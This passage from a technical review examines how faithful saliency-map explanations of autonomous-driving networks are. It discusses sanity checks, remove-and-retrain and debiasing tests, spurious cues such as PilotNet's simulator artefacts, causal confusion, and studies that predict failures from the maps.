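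Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the image. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which can also outline an object but uses no trained network.

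Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Once the top layers were random, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero, but when the researchers ignored the plus and minus signs, the maps remained similar and the shape of a bird was still visible. This is because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. XPeng's maps use the same method, so part of a clear outline around the SUV in front could come from the camera image rather than from anything the planner learned. XPeng could test this by recomputing the map with random weights.

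The tests are not limited to classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of them to detectors.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because any large change in the map counts as a success. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the way researchers randomise the weights affects the result. It also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient map could then change just from the added noise. Even a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would get the best possible score.

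A faithful method can also fail the weight test on a particular image. On an empty road at dusk, the lane markings may be the only strong edges. A network with random weights still responds to contrast, so its output may depend more on the markings than on the dark asphalt, and faithful maps of the trained and random networks would look much alike. But this is unlikely to explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which failed on all the networks and data sets in the test.

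### Masked images are unlike the training images

Deletion has a different problem, called the out-of-distribution objection. A driving network's training data probably contains no roads with a grey hole where the kerb should be. If the steering changes when the kerb is deleted, the reason may be that the kerb mattered or that the image is so unusual.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But the same kind of network, trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way, reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

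Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the most salient pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three data sets, training five new networks for each amount of removal. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods that combine gradients from many slightly noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

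This result is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it seems, because ROAR tests a new network rather than the one that produced the map. If ROAR were given faithful maps of the planner that learned to slow down for parked delivery vans, it would remove the vans from the training images and train a new planner, which could learn to slow down for pedestrians and drive just as well. The maps would then score poorly, even though they were right about the original planner. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network is different and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue has been removed. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, which seems right, but an accident investigator needs to know about the planner that was in the car.

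Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another flaw in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The shape of the removed area can reveal the correct answer. They trained a classifier on the masks alone, which record only whether each pixel was among the most salient. It named the object correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that had the full images. A steering network could use this shape too. If a map marks the lane lines on a bend, removing them leaves two curved grey stripes that a retrained network can steer by.

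Rong and colleagues' method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes it harder to tell which pixels were removed. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The result looks more like an ordinary image, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining it. This answers the objection that ROAR tests the wrong network. It also saves time: on small images, ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

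The evidence for ROAD is that its results are more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill colour and no retraining, and 0.58 with ROAD. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal.

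ROAD only partly answers the objection. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which uses ROAD to check maps of burn scars, notes that the method is meant to reduce some artefacts of removal, not every effect of unfamiliar images. In a street scene, averaging neighbouring pixels can convincingly remove a short piece of lane line, but doing so across a whole lorry leaves a smear that no camera would record.

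ROAR and ROAD also seem to reward blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred saliency maps without using the network or the image. This can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised this suspicion after smoothing made its own maps perform as well as Grad-CAM's.

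Some of that improvement may reflect a better ranking of the pixels, since blurring can average out noise. The result of a simpler experiment by Song and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They removed half the area of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle, and retrained the classifier each time. Its accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing. Neither pattern depends on the network, but ROAR would score the rectangle as by far the better explanation.

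### Fill colour, patch size and baseline

The rectangle experiment also shows how much patch size can matter in a masking test. A lane line eight pixels wide is still easy to see when a scattered half of its pixels are missing, but a patch of 20 by 20 pixels erases a whole piece of it. A test that removes single pixels therefore favours maps with compact highlights over speckled ones. Averaging every map over the same patches first should shrink that advantage and may change the ranking of the methods.

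The fill colour can also reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose map A marks a white lane line and map B marks the grey asphalt beside it. Filling the marked pixels with grey erases the line but barely changes the asphalt, so A ranks higher. Filling them with white barely changes the line but paints a false line on the asphalt, so B ranks higher.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and masking tests that paint pixels black both miss the effect of black pixels. Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero because they don't differ from the baseline, and painting them black leaves them unchanged. If a planner brakes for a black van at night, the map can leave out the van and the test can't detect the omission.

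The most recent demonstration, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, uses breast MRI rather than driving. It tested maps of a transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for 116 test scans, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. "Black" and "white" are values far outside the range of the scans. Attention masking leaves the scan unchanged but stops the transformer from using the removed patches.

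| Order of removal | Black | Scan's minimum value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black fill and Grad-CAM ranks first with white, but their leads are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black fill but clearly better than random with attention masking. With black fill, all the maps do almost the same as a random order, probably because the images were so unnatural that the classifier failed regardless of which parts were missing. A team that had used only black fill might have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

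The comparison also depends on how much is removed. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tie over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead over the first 30% of removal, by 0.110 to 0.117. An engineer who mainly wants to know whether the brightest regions are right would prefer Gradient Attention Rollout.

The study covers one classifier, which was right on only 57% of the test scans, so its ranking of methods may not apply to a planner. The fill seemed to matter less in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, where Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blacked out pixels in their masking tests, then tried blur, noise and other replacements, and report that the trends remained consistent. Nobody can tell in advance which case a driving network will resemble, so it makes sense to test with more than one fill. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based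 Explanations* (2024) similarly proposes a benchmark that evaluates methods across multiple settings.

### Pixels against objects in Nagoya

Kim and Canny's filter, NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment and the removal of objects from PlanT 2.0's input are all masking tests on driving networks, but none compares different post-hoc methods. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, Nagoya University, 2024) compares such methods on three end-to-end networks. Each network takes two successive frames and outputs whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The data set has 500 pairs of frames, each labelled with the available actions.

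Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients score pixels. The fourth method scores objects by masking the bounding box of one vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light at a time and measuring how much the output changes. It then colours the box to show the size of the change.

To compare the two kinds of map fairly, the Nagoya team masked the same share of the image with each. They increased that share from 1% to 60%, the most that the objects ever covered, and measured how similar the network's answers remained to its answers for the full image. In the table, the first number is the area under the curve of similarity against the share masked, where lower is better. The second is people's average rating of how persuasive the maps were, on a scale from 1 to 5. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 combine a convolutional network with a recurrent one, and 3D-CNN applies convolutions across time.

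| Map | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 30.94 / 4.20 | 40.01 / 3.52 | 33.41 / 3.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.01 / 3.31 | 42.18 / 2.74 | 38.97 / 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 / 3.25 | 47.30 / 2.91 | 38.64 / 3.20 |
| Plain gradient | 44.27 / 3.43 | 46.37 / 2.99 | 39.37 / 3.24 |

The object maps scored best on every network, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are more faithful than the pixel maps. On LRCN-18 they scored only slightly better than Integrated Gradients, with an average similarity over the curve of about 0.52 compared with 0.54 (lower is better). The difference is larger on 3D-CNN.

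The bigger problem is that the object method and the test do nearly the same thing, as Zhang and colleagues admit. The method gives an object a high score if masking it changes the output, and the test then masks the high-scoring objects and checks whether the output changes, so we would expect the method to do well. Masking whole boxes also removes compact areas, much like Song and colleagues' rectangles, while masking by a plain gradient map removes scattered pixels. Zhang and colleagues report no results for random boxes or random pixels, so we can't tell how much of the method's lead comes from the shape of the mask.

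Five people with driving licences rated the maps, with at least three rating each scene. They preferred the object maps on all three networks. Among the pixel maps, they rated plain gradients highest on every network, although plain gradients came last in the masking test on two networks and second to last on the third. The rating differences are small and there were few raters, but the result fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

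Zhang and colleagues also revealed each image gradually, most important parts first, and asked the participants which actions were available. The answers matched those for the full image slightly better with the object maps (74.6% to 75.7%) than with the best pixel map on each network (73.5% to 73.9%). The team suggests that object size may explain why people find the object maps persuasive. Masking a large box tends to change the output more, and large objects in a road image are usually close and therefore important. But a distant cyclist may get a low score only because its box is small, which could mislead an engineer.

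### Pruned traffic-sign classifiers

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ROAD to test whether pruning makes gradient maps more faithful for networks that recognise traffic signs. Pruning removes the least important parts of a network, in this case 10% to 20% of the weights. They trained one VGG-16 network on American signs, another on German signs, and a ResNet-18 on the American signs. They pruned some copies of the networks before training and others afterwards, then made maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image.

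Removing the most salient pixels generally reduced the VGG-16 network's accuracy on American signs faster if the network was pruned. On German signs, the accuracy curves for the pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. The unpruned ResNet-18 had an almost flat curve, so it still recognised signs without the pixels its maps marked as most important.

Suwal and colleagues conclude that pruning makes maps more faithful and that people can't rely on post-hoc maps of ordinary, unpruned networks. Even leaving aside the German signs, their evidence is too weak to support these conclusions, because they compared different networks rather than different maps of one network. A pruned network may cope less well with damaged images, so its accuracy would fall faster whichever pixels were missing. The pruned VGG-16 networks were already less accurate on intact American signs (91.3% to 95.4%) than the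 unpruned one (97.6%). Removing pixels at random would have shown whether the maps made any difference, but the paper reports no curve for this.

The flat curve is also ambiguous, because the maps may be wrong or ROAD's fill may restore the sign well enough for the network to recognise it. ROAD fills each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours, and the neighbours of a missing red pixel in a stop sign are mostly red, so the fill will be red.

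Looking at the maps and measuring them also gave different results in this paper. Suwal and colleagues describe the pruned networks' maps as sparser and easier to understand, but they also measured how concentrated the scores were on an index from 0 to 1. For the VGG-16 network on American signs, pruning after training changed the index by no more than 0.01, and pruning before training lowered it by up to 0.25, meaning the scores were more spread out. They respond that the index does not capture the improvement they see in the pictures, but it is at least as likely that they noticed the maps that looked right.

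### Straight roads, repeated frames and closed loops

Steering and planning networks are harder to test than sign classifiers, partly because they often have a default output. On a straight road, a steering network outputs roughly zero. If it also outputs zero when it can't detect the road, masking the lane lines changes nothing, and every map gets a $D$ of zero. The network may still use the lines to correct the car's course when it drifts, so this result doesn't show that it ignores them.

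On a bend, the same default of driving straight makes maps look more faithful than they are. Any serious damage to the image may push the output from 10° towards zero, so the default could account for some of the mean change of 6.3° in the first example. The random order partly controls for this. NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment largely avoids the problem, because moving the lane lines sideways should change the steering even on a straight road.

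Averaging over a whole drive can hide these differences. If nine frames in ten are straight and show no change, mean changes of 6.3° and 2° on the bends shrink to 0.63° and 0.2°, and a small random wobble in the steering could make the two hard to tell apart. Reporting bends and straight roads separately would be better.

When a network takes several video frames as input, masking a region in only one of them can understate how much the network relies on that region. Suppose a network takes eight frames, estimates the bend in the road from each one and averages the results. Masking the lane lines in all eight frames lowers a 10° output to zero, but masking them in only the current frame lowers it to 8.75°, so the lines seem hardly to matter. Masking one frame also makes the lines vanish for an instant, and the network may respond to the flicker.

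Repeated frames also make test sets look larger than they are. Five minutes of driving at 30 frames per second gives 9,000 images, but if they all come from the same road in the same light, they amount to far fewer than 9,000 independent tests. A map could do well on all of them and still fail on a different road.

Finally, the size of a change in one frame is a poor predictor of its effect on the car. Suppose masking a kerb changes the planned curvature, 1/r, by only 0.0005 per metre, which almost any open-loop test would count as negligible. If the error persists, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will be 0.9 metres off course after three seconds. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side, so it will have crossed the line unless other cues make the network steer back. An error twenty times as large that lasts for a single frame moves the car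 sideways by only about two millimetres before the next frame arrives.

A closed-loop masking test would remove the salient region from every frame of a simulated drive and record whether the car leaves its lane or hits something, then repeat the drive with random regions of the same size removed instead. The results would be harder to compare than in an open-loop test, because the scenes in the two drives differ once the car's paths separate. Each new scene also needs a new map, and with Yang and colleagues' method, computing the maps alone would take almost three hours for a GenAD drive of 60 planning steps.

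## Can a saliency map reveal that a driving network relies on the wrong cue?

In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept scoring better in NVIDIA's simulator but became less stable on real roads. Bojarski and colleagues eventually found that the networks were following a spurious cue that the simulator produced. Engineers want saliency maps partly to find faults like this.

### PilotNet and the simulator's artefacts

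The simulator replays video from real drives. When the simulated car leaves the human driver's path, the simulator transforms each recorded frame to show the view from the car's new position. The transformation treats the world as flat, so it distorts anything that sticks up from the ground, such as a lamppost. NVIDIA also used this transformation to make training images showing the view from a car that had strayed, so a network could learn to steer towards wherever the distortion disappeared, which was the path the human had driven. This strategy worked well in the simulator but was useless on a real road, where the images contain no such distortion.

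The team reports that the first hint came from how the networks drove. Some recordings used in the simulator accidentally included lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed these changes perfectly, even though steering by the lane lines would have kept them in their original lane.

The team then designed a test for the fault. Someone drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, first near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge. In simulations based on the two recordings, a network that uses the road should keep to the centre both times, while one that uses the artefacts should drift towards the human's side. The team called this drift "model affinity to perturbation artifacts" (MAPA) and scored it as

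$$\text{MAPA} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{h_R}\right|\times 100\% .$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the simulated car's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, $\bar{y}$ is their mean, and $h_L$ and $h_R$ are the human driver's distances. Distances to the left are positive. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network drove 0.5 metres to the same side each time, the score is 50%. Subtracting $\bar{y}$ removes any constant pull to one side, so a network that drove at 0.7 and −0.3 metres would also score 50%. A network that always drove 0.2 metres left of centre would score 0%, so a score of 0% does not mean that the network drives well.

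Networks trained to copy the human's path often scored above 50%. The team then trained networks to follow hand-labelled lane centres instead. Human drivers wander around the lane centre, so the distortion no longer reliably indicated the right path. These networks scored below 5% and drove very well on the road.

The team's account of this episode doesn't mention saliency maps, so it isn't evidence that a map would have missed the fault. Still, there is reason to doubt that a map would have found it. The networks exploited artefacts even in artificial images of a flat world, and the team concluded that networks can use pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see. If those effects were in the pixels of a lane line, a map would have marked the lane line, and an engineer would have thought the network was using the right cue.

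### The right place but the wrong property

A simplified version of the PilotNet case shows why even a faithful map might not help. Suppose the only useful thing in the image is one lane line. Its position shows how far the car is from the lane centre, and faint traces of the transformation show how far the car is from the human's path. Network A steers by the position and network B steers by the traces. Each corrects its course by the distance it detects, and drives straight if the line isn't visible.

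| Situation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 0.5 m right of centre, human drove in the centre | 0.5 m left | 0.5 m left |
| The same, with the line masked | straight on | straight on |
| Car in the centre, human drove 1 m left of centre | straight on | 1 m left |

The masking test gives the same result for both networks, so maps based on it would be identical. Both maps would be faithful, because the line determines the output in each case. But a location has many properties, including colour, position, sharpness and movement, and the map can't show which of these the network used.

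The third row does separate the networks, because it changes the relationship between the two properties while leaving the line visible. NVIDIA's two drives on the parkway did the same. An engineer could run similar tests for other cues, such as switching a vehicle's brake lights on and off in an image without moving the vehicle, but would have to think of the property first.

### Causal confusion

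Networks that learn to drive by copying people are especially prone to relying on spurious cues. The leading example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a network that learns when to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the human's actions well in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes, so the network fails. A second network, trained on images without the dashboard, has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead and drives well.

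Braking turns the light on, but braking usually lasts many frames, so the light in one frame is also a good predictor of braking in the next. De Haan and colleagues call the failure causal misidentification. Open-loop testing can't detect it, because the light and the braking still occur together in recordings that the network hasn't seen. They stop occurring together only when the network's own outputs control the car. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor performance in use.

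De Haan and colleagues tested this by planting a misleading cue. They trained networks to play the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown from recordings, with a small symbol showing the player's previous action added to each picture. Other networks learned from the same recordings without the symbol. In Pong, the networks trained with the symbol predicted the recorded player's actions better but scored fewer points when they played.

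Their evidence from driving comes from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. This fits the pattern of extra information improving predictions but making the driving worse, although the collision counts varied widely and the comparison doesn't prove that copying past actions was the cause.

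A saliency map could plausibly expose the dashboard light. The light is small and easy to recognise, and anyone who knows how a car works can tell that it should not cause braking. The symbol in the Atari pictures would be just as easy to spot, and would make a good test of a saliency method because the experimenters know the correct answer. They could show people maps from networks trained with and without the misleading symbol, in random order, and count how many faults people find and how many false alarms they raise. The results would depend on whether the experimenters told people to look for the symbol.

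Past actions are harder to spot when the network infers them from several frames of video. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a common form of causal confusion. A network can estimate how fast the car has been going from how quickly the lane markings and parked cars move between frames, then continue at that speed. Its map might highlight the lane markings and parked cars, but so might the map of a network that drives well.

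Two methods find the right cues by intervening, and neither requires anyone to judge a picture. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any combination of its $n$ input factors switched off, which gives $2^n$ possible versions. They then either run different versions and compare their rewards, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. Pfrommer and colleagues change the starting state of the system to find out which factors to mask, and prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a factor that influenced the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm, which are much easier to divide into factors than a street scene.

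### Using maps to predict failures

Some researchers use a computer to analyze the maps instead. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* trains a network to predict PilotNet's steering errors from VisualBackProp masks. This network has the same design as PilotNet and starts from PilotNet's trained convolutional layers. For comparison, the researchers trained another network to predict the errors from the camera image. They counted an error of more than 5 degrees as a failure and measured how many failures each network caught.

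| Steering-wheel angle | Failures caught from masks | Failures caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The masks helped a lot on gentle bends but not at all on the sharpest ones. But the paper doesn't report false alarms, and a network that raises more alarms will catch more failures even if its alarms are no better. The researchers call the results preliminary. They had only 54,000 training images, all from one front camera.

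*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, needed no examples of failures for training. Its program computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame, using 20 noisy copies of the image. It reduces the map to a single number in one of three ways: the map's average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, or the error made in reconstructing it by a second network trained on maps of normal driving. The program gives a warning if the number exceeds a threshold that normal driving should exceed only 5% of the time.

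They tested the program in a simulator with DAVE-2, NVIDIA's original design for PilotNet. The car left the road 349 times. About a third of these failures happened in unfamiliar weather or light, and the rest happened because they had deliberately damaged the network or its training. The version based on changes between frames caught 99% of the failures, and 44% of its warnings were correct. SelfOracle, an older program that looks only for unusual camera images, caught 86%, and 31% of its warnings were correct.

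*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later reported less favourable results for ThirdEye on the same collection of simulations. The team, which included two of the researchers behind ThirdEye, measured time from each simulation's actual frame rate instead of assuming 15 frames per second, and counted 265 failures. They compared ThirdEye with deep ensembles, groups of networks that share a design but start training from different random weights. An ensemble gives a warning when its members disagree about the steering. The F3 score in the table combines the other two columns and gives more weight to catching failures.

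| Method in the 2024 study | Warnings that were correct | Failures caught | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 |

On the damaged networks, ThirdEye still scored much higher than SelfOracle, with an F3 of 84 compared with 57, but the ensembles scored at least 93. Grewal and colleagues also report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. An engineer who only wants a warning therefore has little reason to use saliency maps, at least for lane keeping in this simulator.

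A warning also doesn't identify the wrong cue. ThirdEye's most successful version may not even use the location of the highlights. The formula in Stocco and colleagues averages the changes over all pixels, so increases and decreases cancel out. If all the highlighting moved from the lane lines to the trees but the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The program may compute something slightly different, because the paper describes the scores as strictly positive, which the formula doesn't guarantee. But average brightness, which certainly ignores location, achieved an F3 of 83 in the 2022 study, only two points below the other versions. Most of the predictive information may be in how strongly the steering responds to small changes anywhere in the image.

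### Teaching an American network to drive on the left

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used saliency maps to check whether networks had adapted to Australian roads. They trained PilotNet and ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, on either American images or mirrored American images, with and without further training on 30,000 frames from Australian highways. They computed Integrated Gradients maps for a random selection of test images and measured how much of the saliency lay to the left of the lane, within it and to its right. They expected a well-adapted network to rely more on the left side.

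| Training | PilotNet: saliency on the left | PilotNet: squared error | ResNet: saliency on the left | ResNet: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25.3% | 343.59 | 16.14% | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American | 74.97% | 930.03 | 64.92% | 824.27 |
| American, then Australian | 41.16% | 4.17 | 43.95% | 4.18 |
| Mirrored, then Australian | 53.35% | 3.51 | 52.19% | 3.88 |

The networks trained only on mirrored images relied most on the left and steered worst. PilotNet's squared error of 930 corresponds to a typical error of about 30 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees for the best version. Someone who saw only the maps and expected more saliency on the left would have chosen the worst network.

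Mehraban and colleagues suggest that this network overcompensated, perhaps by relying on features such as mirrored signs. They interpret 53% on the left as a good balance and 75% as a bias, but they had already seen the steering errors, and the maps do not show what the right balance is. They did not test their explanation about signs by masking the signs in the Australian images and measuring whether the steering improved.

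A simpler explanation may be that the steering angles weren't reversed to match the mirrored images. The paper describes mirroring the images but doesn't mention reversing the angles. If the angles stayed the same, the network learned to steer right when the mirrored road bent left. The mirrored-only PilotNet's steering had a correlation of −0.47 with the correct steering, so it did tend to turn the wrong way. Reversing a network's output changes only the sign of each gradient, so a map that ignores sign would look exactly the same for a network that always steers the wrong way as for one that steers correctly.

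### Looking for concepts instead of places

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) try to find out what a planner has detected as well as where. They study GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best one. GTRS gives each path separate scores for things like avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

They insert a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage. This small network encodes the planner's internal activations as 256 units, at most 64 of which can be active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. The hope is for each unit to respond to one recognisable thing. To interpret a unit, they look at the scenes in which it is most active. One unit responds to yellow road markings at left turns, and several respond to a car ahead. To measure a unit's influence, they replace its activation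 with its average value and record how much each score changes.

This revealed a probable spurious cue in GTRS, where a unit that responds to a car ahead influences the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. In the data, a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light, but the score should depend on the light itself. An ordinary saliency map of the chosen path would probably mark the car ahead, which would seem reasonable because the planner also needs to avoid hitting it. A map of the traffic-light score alone would be more likely to expose the problem.

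Even that map could be hard to interpret. GTRS gives the maximum traffic-light score when the scene has no traffic light, so a high score reflects the absence of a violation. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that methods for tracing scores back through a network work best when the output responds to something present in the image.

They also compute maps for individual units, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and warn that these maps "may be deceptive". A unit may respond to the layout of a whole scene, or to lighting or weather, which a heat map can hardly show. It may also respond to the car's speed, which isn't in the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to produce high scores in the centre of the image, whatever the unit responds to.

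Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard set three suspicious units to zero and measured the planner's driving on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes. The original planner's overall score was 0.524, where higher is better. Inserting the autoencoder lowered it to 0.4963, and zeroing the units then raised it to 0.5926. Zeroing the units also raised the score for staying on the drivable area from 0.7457 to 0.8754 and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 0.9179 to 0.9722, but it lowered the score for progress from 0.6378 to 0.5378.

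This shows that the units affect driving, but not that they represented a wrong cue. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the first unit because it lowered several of the scores, and the other two because they were closely related to it. They don't say what in the scene any of the three responds to. Zeroing the units may just have made the planner more cautious, since a planner that makes less progress has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't report a comparison with zeroing three random units. That comparison matters because some changes to the activations evidently improve the score without removing any identified fault. One of their larger autoencoders raised the overall score to 0.552 with no units zeroed.

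### When a map can expose a wrong cue

A saliency map is most likely to reveal a wrong cue when the cue is a visible object in its own part of the image. DAVE, the small robot car that preceded PilotNet, seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon. A faithful map would probably have marked the sun, and an engineer would have immediately recognized it as the wrong cue.

A map can also show that a network ignores an input. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient between the output of the driving network iPad and its rear camera, and removing the camera did not change the units' activations. They needed the second test because a gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Without such a test, a dark region on a map is ambiguous, as the oncoming lanes were in *Attentional Bottleneck*.

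Even when the cue is visible, someone has to recognise it as wrong. For a demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, NVIDIA trained PilotNet on images of the test course. When the fencing and banners around the course changed, the car no longer stayed in its lanes, and the team had to retrain the network with different objects around the edge. A map made before the change might have marked the banners, but an engineer could easily have approved, since the banners did show where the course ended. A similar question arises with the parked cars that PilotNet's map marked on a residential street. Whether they are a good cue depends on what PilotNet does when there is a gap between them, which the map doesn't show.

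Suspecting the cue beforehand also helps a great deal. Suppose a wrong cue affects the output in one frame in a thousand. An engineer who looks at 200 random maps has about an 18% chance of seeing an example. If the engineer suspects low sun and chooses frames so that it affects the output in half of them, ten maps will almost certainly include an example. The suspicion often comes from watching the car drive, as it did with PilotNet's lane changes.

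A saliency map is unlikely to expose a cue that people can't see, that is spread across the whole image, or that comes from something other than the cameras, such as the car's past motion. It is just as unlikely to help when the right and wrong cues are in the same place. In those cases, engineers need to change the suspected property and see whether the driving changes, as NVIDIA did when it recorded the same road from both sides of the lane.

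## What is measured when people judge a saliency map by eye?

When a saliency map of a planner marks the lane lines and the car ahead, a viewer may conclude that the planner drives for good reasons, because good drivers use both. This conclusion assumes that the map shows what the planner used, which nobody can check by looking at the map.

People also argue in reverse, assuming that the network is good, seeing that its map marks sensible things, and concluding that the mapping method works. Either conclusion could be right, but a team that draws both from the same pictures is reasoning in a circle, because each conclusion assumes the other.

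### Four cases that look like two

Suppose a planner brakes at a crossing where there is a pedestrian beside a parked delivery van. An engineer doesn't know which of the two it is braking for, and the saliency map marks one of them.

| | Map marks the pedestrian | Map marks the van |
|---|---|---|
| Planner brakes for the pedestrian | plausible and faithful | implausible and unfaithful |
| Planner brakes for the van | plausible and unfaithful | implausible and faithful |

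The engineer can see which column applies but not which row. If the map marks the pedestrian, either the planner is good and the map is right, or the planner is dangerous and the map is wrong. If the map marks the van, the fault could be in the planner or in the map. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, repeats a warning from Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from an error in the model or in the explanation method.

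People usually stop checking once a map marks the pedestrian, but how much the map should reassure them depends on the method that made it. Suppose half of all planners brake for pedestrians and half for vans. Method A marks the right object 90% of the time. Method B responds to human outlines and marks the pedestrian 90% of the time, whatever the planner uses. If a map marks the pedestrian, the chance that the planner brakes for pedestrians is 90% with method A but still 50% with method B. On a planner already known to brake for pedestrians, both methods mark the pedestrian 90% of the time, so a demonstration on that planner would make them look equally reliable. Guided Backpropagation is a real method roughly like B, since its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

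### How many papers rely on appearance

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model, one in five included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason.

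These figures cover explanations of all kinds of model, not just driving networks, and they stop in 2020. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of the past decade's papers claiming human explainability tested the claim with people. Much of the gap between 20% and 0.7% is probably because the first count covered leading conferences, while the second was meant to cover the whole literature. The 2025 paper also cites a survey of explainable reinforcement learning (where agents learn by trial and error) in which 17 of 25 papers included no user testing.

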